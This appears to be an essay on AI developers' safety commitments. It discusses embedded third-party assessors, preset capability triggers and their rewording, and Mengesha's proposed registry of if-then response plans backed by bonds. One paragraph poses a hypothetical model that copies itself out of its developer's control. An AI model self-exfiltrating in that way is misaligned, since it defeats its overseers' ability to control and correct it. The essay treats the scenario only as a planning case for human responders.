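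In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. People working on site can notice a change in practice before the company writes it down. But if OpenAI can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the assessors depend on its goodwill.

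### Triggers fixed in advance

The most direct answer to time inconsistency is for a company to set its trigger before it knows how burdensome compliance will be. The main weakness of this approach is that it can be hard to tell whether the trigger has been reached. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. When the evidence was unclear in this way, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards.

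A company is also more likely to revise an ambiguous threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, as its models were getting close to it. The July text specifies that a constant pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This narrower definition may have delayed the point at which the threshold was met, but Anthropic still declared it met four months later.

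A developer could deal with both problems by freezing a threshold's wording once a model came close to it, and by treating the threshold as crossed unless an outside reviewer agreed by a set date that it had not been. Uncertainty would then lead to more protection, though the developer would sometimes adopt safeguards it did not need, as with any early trigger.

### Mengesha's registry of if-then plans

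The remedies so far concern one company's promises, mostly to prevent harm. Mengesha argues that this emphasis is a mistake. Safety policies assume that prevention will work, and nobody knows what other companies, cloud providers and agencies would do if it failed. His example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Existing policies don't specify a response to such an ambiguous situation, and the people who must respond might first discuss it during the crisis.

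He thinks companies neglect this work because a developer that prepares to respond well pays for the staff and spare capacity itself, while everyone shares the benefits. Other fields have overcome similar problems by assigning duties beforehand. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a time limit, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents.

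Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. Companies and agencies would file if-then plans, which would have to state what resources they had set aside. The registry would date the filings, put them in a standard form, and check for gaps and duplication. It could publish the scenarios while restricting access to sensitive plans.

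Besides access to public computing power, good plans might earn a company lighter regulation or eligibility for government contracts. A company that had posted a bond would lose it if a trigger occurred and it failed to act. If $q$ is the chance that the authority proves the failure, the bond $b$ is large enough when

$$L + qb \ge C, \quad \text{or} \quad b \ge \frac{C - L}{q}$$

With the earlier figures and a 70 percent chance of proving a breach, the developer needs a bond of $50 million. If tying up that money costs 8 percent a year, the bond costs $4 million annually, much less than the $20 million a believable promise was worth. A bond posted under a private contract can also survive the repeal of a safety law, unlike a fine.

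For a real frontier model, a delay might cost far more than $50 million, and the bond would have to increase with that cost. The authority also needs a trigger that it can verify. A company could file a trigger so extreme that it would never occur, or promise only to "convene a meeting" when the trigger occurred. This is the vagueness problem again, and the panel could counter it only by scoring plans strictly and rewarding specific ones. To stop a company from rewriting its plan at the last moment, the registry could apply the bond to the version on file some months before the trigger occurred.

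Mengesha says the registry could also fail if its scenarios are too narrow, if companies file plans they cannot carry out, or if industry or officials capture the process. He replies that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. His precedent, the health regulations, is a little discouraging, since he concedes that countries' capacity to carry them out still lags behind their formal commitments.

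Mengesha's evidence that the registry would improve cooperation is indirect. He cites experiments in which groups had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. Investment collapsed when players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the others would do, which a registry could reduce. But a registry could not reduce uncertainty about the threshold itself, which is what the experiments examined.

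The smallest version he describes needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. A few developers could start one without waiting for legislation. The exercises might be the most valuable part, because a company that has promised to suspend a model within a day would have to show that somebody on duty knows how to do it.
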